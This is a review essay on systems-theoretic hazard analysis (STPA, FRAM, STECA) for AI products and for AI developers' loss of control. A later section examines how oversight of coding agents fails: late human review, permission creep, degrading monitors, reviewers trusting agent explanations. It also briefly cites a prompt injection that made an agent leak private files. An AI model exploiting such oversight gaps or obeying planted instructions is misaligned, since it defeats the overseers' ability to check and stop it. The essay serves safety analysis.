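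Even the power supplies can share a cause of failure. If both are plugged into a circuit that fails on one day in 5,000, the hospital will lose the tool about once every 14 years, however reliable the supplies are.

### Using the two together

The methods fit together fairly naturally. The analyst uses STPA to decide what goes into the model and the reverse stress test to find the limits. The analyst starts with a hazard from STPA and agrees with the stakeholders on a measurable point of failure. The control structure shows which quantities to link, in this case the threshold, the number of flags and the radiologists' capacity. The unsafe control actions show which of these move together. An analyst who varied sensitivity and specificity separately would test settings that the managers can't choose.

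The analyst uses the results to revise the requirements. For the constructed hospital, the analyst could amend R-2, the rule on lowering the threshold, to require that a new threshold produce no more than 120 flags a day on the past month's scans.

Component failures belong in the same model because they can combine with decisions that are safe by themselves. If the managers choose the setting with 84% sensitivity and 86% specificity, a full staff completes 65.5% of urgent scans on time, and the hospital passes. If they keep the original threshold and one absent radiologist reduces the daily capacity from 120 to 90, 63% are on time, and the hospital still passes. If both happen together, only 49% are on time, and the hospital fails. Staff records would show how often a radiologist is absent. If that happens on one day in 20, the hospital would fail on about 18 days a year with a threshold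 that had passed its test.

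## Published analyses of AI products and tools

The hypothetical hospital example shows how STPA can find an interaction failure, but whoever invents an example can choose failures that suit the method. Analyses of real AI products are a harder test, although many of the published ones cover prototypes that were not yet in use.

The broadest analysis comes from Rismani and colleagues, who have revised their paper since 2024. It covers three systems that work in different ways. One is a sepsis alert for premature babies that uses a linear model, which adds up weighted measurements. Another is an insulin controller that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The third uses image generators to turn a filmmaker's written prompts into storyboard pictures.

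### Where the information came from

For the sepsis alert, the lead author met a developer and a data scientist and relied mainly on a published article about the tool. The researchers report no interviews with the doctors or nurses who would receive the alerts. For the insulin controller, she met two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom had developed dosing algorithms. These meetings were monthly for eight months according to the paper, but every two weeks from February to August 2023 according to its supplement. For the image generators, she consulted developers and artists through eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

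The lead author carried out the analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. She also compared the hazards with the research literature and experts' views. For the image generators, applying STPA to one part of the system took her 10 to 12 hours once she had the information.

Each system has three parts, with a control diagram for each, which makes nine diagrams.

| System | Part analysed | Unsafe control actions |
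|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Collecting and processing data | 9 |
| Sepsis alert | Developing and evaluating the model | 12 |
| Sepsis alert | Clinical use | 12 |
| Insulin controller | Dosing inside the device | 17 |
| Insulin controller | Designing the learning program | Not stated |
| Insulin controller | Patient care | Not stated |
| Image generators | Preparing training data | 22 |
| Image generators | Combining models into a product | 16 |
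| Image generators | A filmmaker's use | 9 |

The analyses list at least 97 unsafe control actions in total, but the counts are a poor guide to which system is more dangerous because they depend partly on how finely the analysts word the entries. The analysts examined four control actions each for the sepsis data and the image data, and wrote 9 entries for one and 22 for the other.

The diagrams are also simplified. The one for clinical use of the sepsis alert leaves out nurses and parents. The one for the sepsis data has separate boxes for data collectors and data processors, although the same people did both jobs. An analyst could therefore spend time on a breakdown in communication between the two that was unlikely in this project.

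### Malfunctions, design decisions and coordination

Rismani and colleagues found their three kinds of unsafe action (malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination) in different places. Inside the insulin device, most unsafe actions were malfunctions that gave the patient too much or too little insulin, and they found none that directly involved social or ethical risks.

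The analysis lists seven loss scenarios for the device. Three involve hardware faults: an inaccurate glucose monitor, a broken monitor, and a damaged pump or tube. An engineer using FMEA would probably have listed all three. Two others concern the design and training of the learning program.

The remaining two are closer to interaction failures. The pump's controller may be poorly matched to the program's commands, or the monitor may take readings more or less often than expected. Suppose the program is written for readings five minutes apart, but the monitor sends one every 15. If glucose falls by 15 units between two readings, the program calculates a drop of 3 units a minute when the true rate is 1. It could then cut the dose too sharply, even though the readings and the arithmetic are both correct.

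The alert in the sepsis analysis is supposed to predict sepsis before a doctor suspects it. One hazard is therefore a poor design decision, training the model on features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order a blood test when they suspect sepsis, a model trained on records of those tests may learn to detect the doctors' suspicion rather than the illness. It would perform well on test data with the same flaw but poorly when it had to give the first warning. Machine learning engineers call this *leakage*, and a careful audit of the data could find it without STPA.

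The analysts found mainly coordination failures in how data was prepared for the image generators. A responsible AI team sets requirements for the data, and a product team builds the filters. If the responsible AI team has too many reviews and sends its requirements late, the product team may go ahead with old filters. The analysts linked such delays to all three hazards they identified for the training data: poor-quality pairs of text and images, harmful content, and a lack of diversity.

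A finished image product contains at least three models: one to screen prompts, one to generate images, and one to screen the results. In the analysts' diagram, the product team gets no feedback from the model that screens the results. The team may also reuse a threshold chosen for a different product. The filter then works as configured, but an artist with a legitimate prompt gets no image.

The missing feedback between data collectors and model developers can also hide the source of a problem. If the collectors left out some conditions in which people will use the model, the developers might see only weak results and blame the training. Rismani and colleagues argue that a control structure helps trace a harm back to the data, the model or its use. Their claim is plausible, but they traced possible harms rather than one that had occurred.

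### The PHASE guideline

The researchers turned their experience into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). It keeps STPA's four steps and adds the broader range of losses, the changing role of AI components, and the scenarios about changing capabilities.

PHASE grew out of earlier work by Rismani and colleagues. They had asked machine learning practitioners about FMEA and STPA, and the practitioners particularly liked that STPA starts with harms and maps complicated systems. The researchers then compared the two methods on text-to-image models, before the two medical cases. They concluded that STPA gave a more structured way to look for sources of harm and took more account of context, such as how a company organises development.

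PHASE's developers tried out the guideline with students in a graduate ethics course and at workshops, and used the feedback to improve it. They don't report whether people who used PHASE found more hazards than people who used the handbook. They acknowledge that three cases can't represent all of AI and that the results depend on the analyst. The method is flexible enough that one analyst may include social factors and another may leave them out.

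### Would an audit miss a misread alert?

Rismani and colleagues' main argument for analysing whole systems is that the sepsis model could pass an audit and clinicians could still misread its alerts. This scenario is hypothetical, since they didn't run such an audit and no clinicians were using the tool.

The argument is limited but still sound. An audit of the model compares its predictions with the babies' diagnoses, and that comparison doesn't depend on what a doctor does next. In one of the researchers' scenarios, a doctor takes the absence of an alert as a sign that the baby is at low risk.

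Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose doctors without the tool recognise 60 of 100 sepsis cases early. The tool flags 50 of the 100, and doctors act on every alert. If they remain equally attentive to the other 50, they recognise 60% of those, for a total of 80. If the absence of an alert reassures them and they recognise only 10% of the other 50, the total is 55, five fewer than without the tool. The audit would measure a sensitivity of 50% in both cases.

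But outperforming a model audit is weak evidence for STPA. A component-based analysis could also list the clinician as a component, as with the parent in the bathtub example. It is also unclear how much the control structure contributed. A physician who misunderstands the model's output is the first hazard on the researchers' list for clinical use, and they probably wrote that list before they drew the diagram. If so, they found the hazard because they included the physician within the system boundary. The later steps help explain why the physician misunderstands the output, for instance because frequent false alarms have made alerts seem unimportant.

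*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to support STPA more directly. The researchers are developing MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients who can't hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold the patient because of the radiation. The researchers found that many hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misinterpreting the state of the system, rather than from failed components. For example, a robot arm could start to move before the patient is ready.

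The researchers used Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA for unsafe actions that arise when people interact with the robot. In SHARD, analysts consider what would happen if each service the robot provides were missing, unprompted, early, late or wrong in value.

This makes it hard to credit STPA with the result. The two methods covered different problems, and SHARD's prompts are so similar to STPA's four types of unsafe control action that either method could identify a movement that happens too early. The study provides stronger evidence that interaction hazards are common in such a robot than that an analyst needs STPA to find them.

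### Turning a hazard into a rule that software can enforce

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn a list of hazards into rules that a separate program can enforce on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email.

One analysis considers an agent that resolves calendar clashes. It has tools to list events, change an event and send an email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

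Each tool worked as intended, but the leak came from combining a tool that reads private information with one that sends messages. The researchers cite a real case on the software platform GitHub, where an attacker planted instructions that caused an agent to read private files and publish their contents.

They derive losses from stakeholders' values, as the handbook suggests, and write a requirement to prevent each important loss. They then rewrite each requirement in terms of tools and data.

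| Loss | Requirement | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user's private information leaks. | Emails contain only essential details of the event, unless the user authorises more. | An email must exclude any data that is private to its recipient. Details of an event are private to people who aren't attending it. |
| Attendees learn of a change too late. | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change. | Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee. |

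A program outside the agent would intercept every tool call before it runs. It could block the call, require another call, allow it without confirmation, or ask the user to confirm it. The researchers want to reserve confirmation for ambiguous or high-stakes actions, because people stop reading requests when they see too many.

The program also needs information about which data are private and what each tool can do. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that currently offers this information only as optional hints. The researchers propose making such labels compulsory. The program could then block any transfer of data labeled "private" to a tool that writes to the outside world, without relying on a language model to judge the email.

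The researchers evaluated the idea with Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Its analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still create an event, move it and notify people under the rules. The researchers haven't yet built the program that would intercept the calls or tested the rules on real tools.

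The guarantee therefore applies to the model in Alloy, and it depends on correct labels. If a tool labels the clinic appointment "public", the rule lets it through. Derived information is also difficult to handle. The researchers want anything derived from private information to be private too. The agent chose the meeting's new time because of the private appointment, so on a strict reading it couldn't tell the colleagues when to meet. Somebody has to decide which kinds of influence count as derivation, or ask the user for permission to share the new time.

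The most cautious policy mentioned in the paper blocks every email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. The agent presumably has to list the events to find the clash, so this policy would prevent one loss but cause the other by blocking the notices that the second rule requires.

Doshi and colleagues don't present a control structure or a table of unsafe control actions for their agent. Their work is good evidence that analysts can turn a loss into a rule precise enough to check, but weaker evidence that STPA finds agent hazards that an experienced developer would miss. A fuller analysis would also treat the intercepting program as a controller that can act unsafely. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, on which Hong also worked, gives an example of such a controller, an output check that suppresses correct answers.

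### Requirements for ethics

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) use STPA to derive requirements for ethical principles. They build an *assurance case*, an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system meets its requirements. In their worked example, transparency, they identify eight losses and 11 hazards.

Some rows give nearly the same statement as the hazard, the unsafe action and the constraint. In one, the hazard is that explanations of the model or its outputs are wrong, the unsafe action is that the AI system provides the wrong explanation, and the constraint is that it must not. None of these entries specifies a context. A more useful unsafe action might be "the tool gives an applicant's qualifications as the reason for a low score when a gap in employment caused it, and a recruiter is deciding whether to overrule the score." Several of the listed losses, such as the loss of documentation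 about training data, are closer to causes of losses.

In the later, more specific tables, Zhou and Chen suggest causes of wrong explanations, such as unsuitable data or wrong settings in the explanation method. One resulting requirement is to confirm that the data used to test explanations resemble the inputs the system actually receives, and they name a method for testing this.

They then apply their web platform, also called E-LENS, to a tool that shortlists job applicants. The supplier answers questions about ethics and provides evidence, some of it calculated from the data and the model. Validators and regulators comment until they are satisfied, and the platform produces a report. Zhou and Chen present this as evidence that the approach is effective, but they do not report the number of applications, any measurement of bias or any example of a problem that the process uncovered.

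Applicants are also not one of the seven kinds of stakeholder. The "AI users" are people who rely on the tool to make decisions, so applicants fall under the general public, which Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of who depends on whom. An analysis that started with applicants would probably have listed the loss of a fair chance at a job first.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) contains more concrete entries. Its authors built a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis, then applied STPA to that kind of tool. The controllers include the language model, the checks on its output and an engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved. The authors say that these hazards never come up in classical STPA, but they found them using its four standard types of unsafe action, so the novelty is in the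 system they chose to analyse.

Other researchers have extended STPA to deliberate attacks. *SAMD* (2026) describes a tool that combines databases of known vulnerabilities with language models to suggest how false data could cause harm through AI-enabled medical devices.

### What the analysts could check

A list of hazards is partly a prediction, so researchers can compare it with complaints, incident reports or trials. They could not do this for the systems that nobody was using. Image generators were already available to the public, and some of the hazards Rismani and colleagues found match known harms, such as sexual images made without the subject's consent. But an analyst can easily identify a harm they already know about. The researchers also list a hazard they believe is new, the effect of English-word filters on how vocabulary changes, but offer no test of it.

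Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, was also in use. De Troya and colleagues describe the municipal staff as the tool's product owner and three people who work on algorithm governance. The researchers didn't involve developers, because they were mainly studying the public register, and they list no caseworkers among the participants. The ombudsmen's case files would be a good place to check whether the predicted hazards occur.

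| System | Access to insiders | Outputs | Checked against events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert (Rismani and colleagues) | A developer and a data scientist | Three diagrams, 33 unsafe control actions, loss scenarios | No; clinicians weren't using it |
| Insulin controller (Rismani and colleagues) | Two reinforcement learning researchers, over several months | Three diagrams, 17 unsafe control actions for one of them, loss scenarios | No; it was still at the research stage |
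| Image generators (Rismani and colleagues) | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | Three diagrams, 47 unsafe control actions, loss scenarios | Only in that some hazards match known harms |
| Avola (de Troya and colleagues) | Municipal staff, including the product owner; no developers | System maps, a control structure, hazards | No; the hazards rest on the register and participants' accounts |
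| MammoBot (Stefanakos and colleagues) | Full; the researchers are building it with clinicians and patient representatives | New and refined safety requirements | No; it is a research prototype |
| Calendar agent (Doshi and colleagues) | Not applicable; the researchers invented it | Two requirements, two rules, a formal model | No; they checked only the formal model |
| Recruitment tool (Zhou and Chen) | Not stated | A checklist process and a report | No; they give no measured results |

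## Published analyses of AI developers and loss of control

Companies that develop AI also use it to write their own software. If an AI agent can change the code a company uses to train, test and monitor its models, a missing check could affect later models as well as the current one. A few researchers have applied STPA to this setting, usually under the heading of *loss of control*.

"Loss of control" has no fixed meaning. According to Barrett and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report uses the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain control. Carlucci and colleagues set a lower bar, under which a company has lost control when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop an AI's changes to the company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployments in time to prevent serious harm. An AI that does exactly what people ask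 could cause this by working faster than anyone can check.

### A developer assembled from public documents

Without inside access to a company, Carlucci and colleagues assembled a description of a generic developer from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about their safety rules, models and monitoring, and from laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. They then asked what could still go wrong if the company already secures its models, monitors its coding agents, has people review code before it enters shared codebases, restricts what at least some agents can reach, and lets staff report problems.

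They decided against estimating probabilities because there is no accepted way to break loss of control into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature. They also rejected fault trees and FMEA, for much the same reasons as the handbook, but without running either method to see what it would miss.

They chose three methods that look at different things.

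| Method | What the analyst examines | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Whether governance documents describe complete control loops | 21 control relationships; about 50 gaps or inconsistencies |
| STPA | How control actions could be unsafe | 6 losses, 8 hazards, 7 control actions, 22 unsafe control actions; about 250 scenarios grouped into 35 general patterns |
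| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | How ordinary variations in work combine | 6 functions; 4 patterns |

### Actions without a named owner

STECA comes from aviation. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) introduced it for systems that exist only as a *concept of operations*, a document written before detailed design that describes how people will run the system. The paper cites an estimate that 70–80% of the decisions affecting safety come at this early stage, when older methods have little to analyze. One early analysis of an air traffic system listed "human error" as a possible cause of hazards, which applies to almost any system and gives a designer nothing to change.

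An analyst using STECA reconstructs the control loops described in the document: who decides, how the decision takes effect, and how the decision-maker learns the result. The analyst then checks whether each loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety constraint, and whether controllers coordinate. The fullest account is Fleming's MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015).

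AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public documents. Where the documents were silent about governance, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. The documents covered the technical safeguards fairly well, and most of the problems there concerned whether a safeguard was fast enough or had enough capacity. They covered management much more thinly. Four control actions had no named owner:

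- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the AI may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of AI, and writing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, also a duty under SB 53

The documents also describe automated safeguards that limit an agent's access and commands, but they don't identify who writes the limits or keeps them up to date. Reviewers look at changes one at a time, so an agent that gained one reasonable permission a week would have 52 more after a year, and nobody would have had to approve the whole set.

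The researchers' third finding is that a senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody has matching authority to narrow its use. This is the weakest of the three findings, because their table gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The documents also include a power to pause or restrict a model after deployment but don't assign it to anyone, so it is already one of the four actions above. The finding therefore supports only a narrower point, that the documents don't say who would withdraw a temporary authorisation.

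A missing controller in an air traffic concept may also mean that the designers haven't chosen one yet, whereas an AI company may have chosen one without publishing the name. Carlucci and colleagues accept this and present the gaps as findings about the public record. Combining several companies' documents into one generic developer may also understate the gaps, because a controller named by only one company is treated as present for the generic developer.

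In a second pass, the researchers compared the requirements with outside evidence, such as operational research and whistleblower accounts, and marked each one as met, violated or unknown. They don't report how many requirements fell into each group, so readers can't tell how often a gap found on paper also exists in practice.

### Commands that come too late

In the study's STPA control structure, the software engineer can instruct the coding agent, change its permissions or stop it. The oversight team can stop the agent or replace its output with a more trusted model's. The agent can write code and run commands.

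Of the 22 unsafe control actions, seven involve withholding an action, seven involve giving one, and eight involve bad timing. None involves an action that ends too soon or lasts too long. This is a little surprising because permissions stay in force until somebody changes them, but the table lists excess permissions under withholding.

Carlucci and colleagues' most developed example is the one described earlier, in which the oversight team stops an agent too late. In one company's account, which they cite, a person reviews a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. In another's, agents sometimes work for hours or a whole day. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour run, and a person reviews it 30 minutes after the run ends. The reviewer sees the change seven and a half hours after it happened. Eliminating the 30-minute wait would still leave a seven-hour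 delay, so the company would have to review work during the run or make the runs shorter. However, the two figures come from different companies, and it may be that neither combines such long runs with a 30-minute wait for review.

Hazard H-6 in the hazard list covers this situation, in which the AI works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. But the table links the late stop to three other hazards and not to H-6, so a reader looking for the causes of H-6 would miss the paper's main example.

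The loss scenarios have similar problems. A language model drafted them for Thomas's four classes, the researchers checked them, and a second instance of the model grouped them into patterns. The text gives about 30 patterns, but the table lists 35. Many, such as slow approval procedures or people each assuming that somebody else will act, would apply to any large organisation. One pattern, in which a controller overcorrects after an incident and creates a new kind of error, fits the hospital's managers fairly well.

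The grouping seems to have lost some information. The table links only one pattern, excessive trust based on past performance, to the agent writing harmful code. Another pattern, output that is safe by itself but creates a vulnerability when combined with what is already in the system, is linked to the agent *not* writing code when it should. This pattern is the closest the list comes to an interaction failure. The researchers do warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios people consider, and they call the list a set of candidates.

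### Safeguards that weaken together

FRAM, developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, explains accidents differently. According to *Introduction to FRAM*, failures and successes both come from the everyday variability of people's work. For example, a reviewer who skims routine changes saves time on most days but occasionally lets a fault through.

The analyst lists the activities, called functions, that make up the work. Each has up to six aspects: its input, output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what regulates it, and its timing. Two functions are coupled when the output of one feeds into the other. The analyst then asks how each function normally varies and what happens when several vary at once, which Hollnagel calls *resonance*.

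Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions: directing the agent, generating code, reviewing and merging it, monitoring the agent, providing the computing infrastructure, and setting policies. The most interesting pattern they found arises because policies affect the first four functions at once. Staff under pressure to work faster add exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all weaken oversight of the agent.

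To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a monitor, a set of automated tests and a human reviewer each independently miss 10% of faulty changes. All three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 faulty changes. If each miss rate rises to 20%, all three miss 8 in 1,000. The people responsible for each safeguard see its miss rate double, but the company lets through eight times as many faulty changes. If the number of faulty changes also doubles, it lets through 16 times as many.

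The other patterns are more specific to AI. One is the mismatch between a new model and monitoring calibrated to the old one. In another, code and tests written by the agent gradually become the standard by which the company judges the agent's later work, so any consistent bias in them becomes harder to notice. In the last, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code and confirms the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The researchers think this could happen to careful reviewers too, because the cause isn't a shortage of time.

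All four patterns came from the FRAM analysis and shouldn't count as evidence for STPA, but the STPA results overlap with them considerably. One STPA hazard is a mismatch between safeguards and the model's capabilities, and in one loss scenario a controller becomes less responsive after repeated false alarms. Barrett and colleagues also point out that Leveson expects controls to degrade over time. An analyst using STPA could have asked whether several safeguards might degrade for the same reason, but in this study that insight came from the FRAM analysis.

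The patterns are also hypotheses. The *FRAM Handbook* (2018) bases functions on how people actually do the work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how the work is supposed to be done. They also had to depart from FRAM's assumption that technology varies little, because an AI agent's output varies a great deal. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately works against its controls. Carlucci and colleagues report dropping two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

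Confirming drift would require months of records. The researchers suggest that regulators consider requiring regular reports on the time from alert to intervention, the number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Under their proposal, an auditor would receive the full data in confidence and the public would see only summaries, because the details could help an attacker.

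### Would model evaluations have missed these problems?

Carlucci and colleagues write that none of their findings would appear in capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do), alignment benchmarks (whether it behaves as intended) or propensity tests (what it tends to do). They did not run any of these tests for comparison, and they had no actual deployment to test because they analysed a generic company.

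The claim is true almost by definition for the governance gaps, because testing a model can't show who owns an access policy. But an auditor with a good checklist could probably find the same gap in the same documents, so the claim is a better argument for examining governance than for using STECA.

The claim is weaker where people and the model interact, as when a reviewer relies on the agent's explanation. Researchers could plant 100 faults in some code, give one group of reviewers the code with the agent's explanations, and give a similar group the code alone. If the first group caught 50 faults and the second caught 70, the experiment would have measured an effect that the FRAM analysis only suggests. Such an experiment would also be an evaluation, but of the reviewers and the model together. AI developers already run some tests that cover more than the model, such as giving an agent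 a harmful goal to see how their monitors respond.

The researchers' sources also limit what they can claim to have discovered. The review delay and the day-long tasks come from documents that the developers wrote, so the developers knew about both. The analysis adds connections between such facts, for instance that a monitor's risk score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code. These connections are useful, but nobody has shown that the developers' staff hadn't already made them.

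A fair test would need a real deployment in which one team runs evaluations, another uses the systems methods, and both teams' lists are later compared with what went wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* claims only that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and that it could complement model evaluations or check their coverage.

### Prompts for analysts

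An analyst who knows a control loop well may still not know how AI could affect it. Barrett and colleagues wrote a table of just over 20 prompts to help with this. Each row links a breached safety constraint, a control action and a type of scenario to a characteristic of AI that could explain the breach. One such characteristic is the AI's high value. People may know they should take a system offline but leave it running because their revenue or an essential service depends on it.

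The researchers examined the control loop one component at a time. For the controller's decisions, they suggest asking whether people might relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong yet, when they may only have been lucky. For the process model, they suggest asking whether people overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do. People who underestimate it design safeguards for a weaker system, while those who overestimate it give it a job it can't do.

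Analysts read the table from effect to cause. Barrett and colleagues also show how to reverse it, so someone drafting regulation can start with a characteristic of AI and see what it might lead to.

The prompt about AI systems that change through learning or updates is useful because it should lead an analyst to ask what the overseers know about the version now running. But one row gives "human error" as the characteristic of AI, which is as generic as the entry that Fleming and Leveson criticized.

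Barrett and colleagues apply the table to an invented intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb threats. Human overseers sample both flagged and unflagged chats, and they can update the agent or change the terms it looks for. In one scenario, the agent has found patterns that predict threats better than the overseers' terms do. The overseers notice that it isn't flagging some chats that contain the terms, so they correct the agent, which makes detection worse. Whether this is an interaction failure depends on the specification. If the agent was supposed to find threats by any reliable means, it met its specification, and the overseers' correction was the unsafe control action. If it was supposed to use the terms, it failed to meet its specification.

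In another scenario, the overseers miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples. Even a correct calculation might not help much. If one in 10,000 unflagged chats contains a missed threat and the overseers sample 500 unflagged chats, they have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.9999^500) of finding at least one missed threat. They would usually find none and might conclude that the agent is reliable. Their other source of feedback, news of threats from elsewhere, is therefore important.

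The only loss listed for this example is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. One row of the later table mentions people affected by false alarms, but the list doesn't include the loss of privacy for people whose chats the agency reads. Privacy comes up only as a possible cause of a missed threat, when an agent trained to value it declines to flag chats that would identify someone. A civil liberties group would probably have listed different losses.

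The researchers found the table straightforward to apply, and many of its rows fitted the example. They wrote both the table and the example, though, and several of the scenarios follow the rows closely. The exercise shows that an analyst can turn the general prompts into specific scenarios, but not that the prompts help analysts find anything they would otherwise miss. The researchers didn't compare their approach with any other.

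The paper notes that the table covers only one simple loop, in which people oversee a system that contains AI while it is in operation. The table doesn't cover several AI agents acting together, AI that improves itself, or AI that does the overseeing. The paper leaves open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. It might be impossible to build an effective control structure for such a system, and the paper suggests that trying to draw one could help designers see that they shouldn't build the system.

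Barrett and colleagues cite Elif Ayvali's *Beyond Alignment* (March 2025) as a demonstration of STPA during AI development. Some of the causes in their own example also arise at that stage. The agency's agent learned during training to put privacy ahead of flagging threats. An analyst who looks only at operation can ask how the overseers would notice this priority. If the control structure includes the developers, the analyst can also ask who chose that training goal and whether anyone told them what the agency would use the agent for.

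## What comparisons with component-based methods have measured

Most published STPA analyses of AI did not compare STPA with another method. Determining whether STPA catches failures that a component-based method misses requires comparing the results of both methods on the same system.

Nobody appears to have published a measured comparison of STPA with a reverse stress test, for AI or for anything else. Comparisons with FMEA or fault trees on AI systems are rare and give few numbers. For instance, Rismani and colleagues preferred STPA to FMEA for text-to-image models, but they were judging the methods and did not measure what each one found. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study of autonomous vehicles by Schmidt and colleagues, who found that STPA identified many types of failure and included factors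 that cut across systems.

The best numbers come from two studies of conventional engineering systems. Neither involved a learned model.

### An experiment with 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had students at the University of Stuttgart apply STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to three systems: the software that controls train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. Most were master's students who knew something about embedded software. Five had a background in fault trees or FMEA.

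The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups of seven. Each group used every method once and analysed every system once, so that a strong group or an easy system would not by itself favour one method. For each task, a group had two hours of training followed by up to two hours of analysis. Its members then compared their findings and merged them into one list of software safety requirements, which gave nine lists in all.

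| Method | Mean share of requirements | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |

STPA's lead in effectiveness was statistically significant against both rivals (p = 0.021 against FMEA and 0.001 against fault trees).

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of the real problems that a search finds. They had no list of the real problems, so they divided the number of requirements from each method by the number from all three. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, so either no two groups wrote down the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total includes duplicates. If it includes duplicates, three groups with identical lists would each score a third, whether those lists were complete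 or nearly empty.

The lists also seem to have been short. For one of the systems, the published means, medians and standard deviations are consistent with a total of 19 requirements, with nine from STPA, six from FMEA and four from fault trees. These are the smallest whole numbers that fit, and the true counts could be multiples of them. If the smallest numbers are right, STPA produced three more requirements than FMEA for that system.

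The STPA groups also worked longer. STPA's average share is 36% larger than FMEA's, but its share per minute is only about 10% larger. The per-minute comparison probably understates STPA's advantage, because people tend to find the obvious problems first, and another 22 minutes might not have helped the FMEA groups much. The STPA groups may also have run out of time, since the published figures imply that they took 112, 115 and 120 minutes of a 120-minute session.

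For the second column, the researchers sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or missing feedback. STPA scored only about seven points higher than FMEA on this measure. One of their two sources for the types was Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which covers everything an analyst using STPA is supposed to look for.

The paper doesn't report which requirements came from one method alone, so it can't show whether STPA found interaction failures that FMEA missed. It also doesn't measure how many requirements were wrong or unnecessary.

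### Two analysts and a car that brakes by itself

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) addresses the question about interactions more directly, because it sorts hazards by kind. The system it analyzes uses radar and a camera to detect obstacles in front of a car, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier study. Beer, a consultant with about 25 years in software testing, then did an FMEA from the same documents without looking at the STPA results. Neither had a time limit. They estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about equally long, but nobody had measured the time.

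Sulaman and colleagues report finding 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA. Thirteen were common to both methods, nine came only from STPA, and eight came only from FMEA. The researchers conclude that the methods gave similar results and complemented each other.

The figure of nine looks like a mistake. In their matching, two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so the 13 common hazards on the FMEA list are only 11 on the STPA list. That leaves 11 that only STPA identified. Their percentages for each kind of hazard also work only with 11. The table below converts these percentages back into counts. One hazard can belong to several kinds.

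| Kind of hazard | STPA alone (11) | Both methods (11) | FMEA alone (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component interaction | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the closest thing in either study to a direct test of the claim about interactions. STPA found all five interaction hazards and FMEA found three, which is a difference in the predicted direction but of only two hazards. Two hazards drawn at random from the 19 that only one method found would both come from STPA's 11 about 32% of the time (11/19 × 10/18).

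The counts in this row also depend on who classified the hazards. Sulaman classified them and Beer reviewed the result, so both knew which method had found each hazard. Two of the hazards that only FMEA found are failures to switch between automatic and manual braking. An analyst could reasonably classify these as failures of interaction between the driver and the machine, which would make the count two for each method.

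Those two hazards, which STPA missed, were among three that tied for the highest risk score in Beer's FMEA, 80 out of a possible 125. The score multiplies ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

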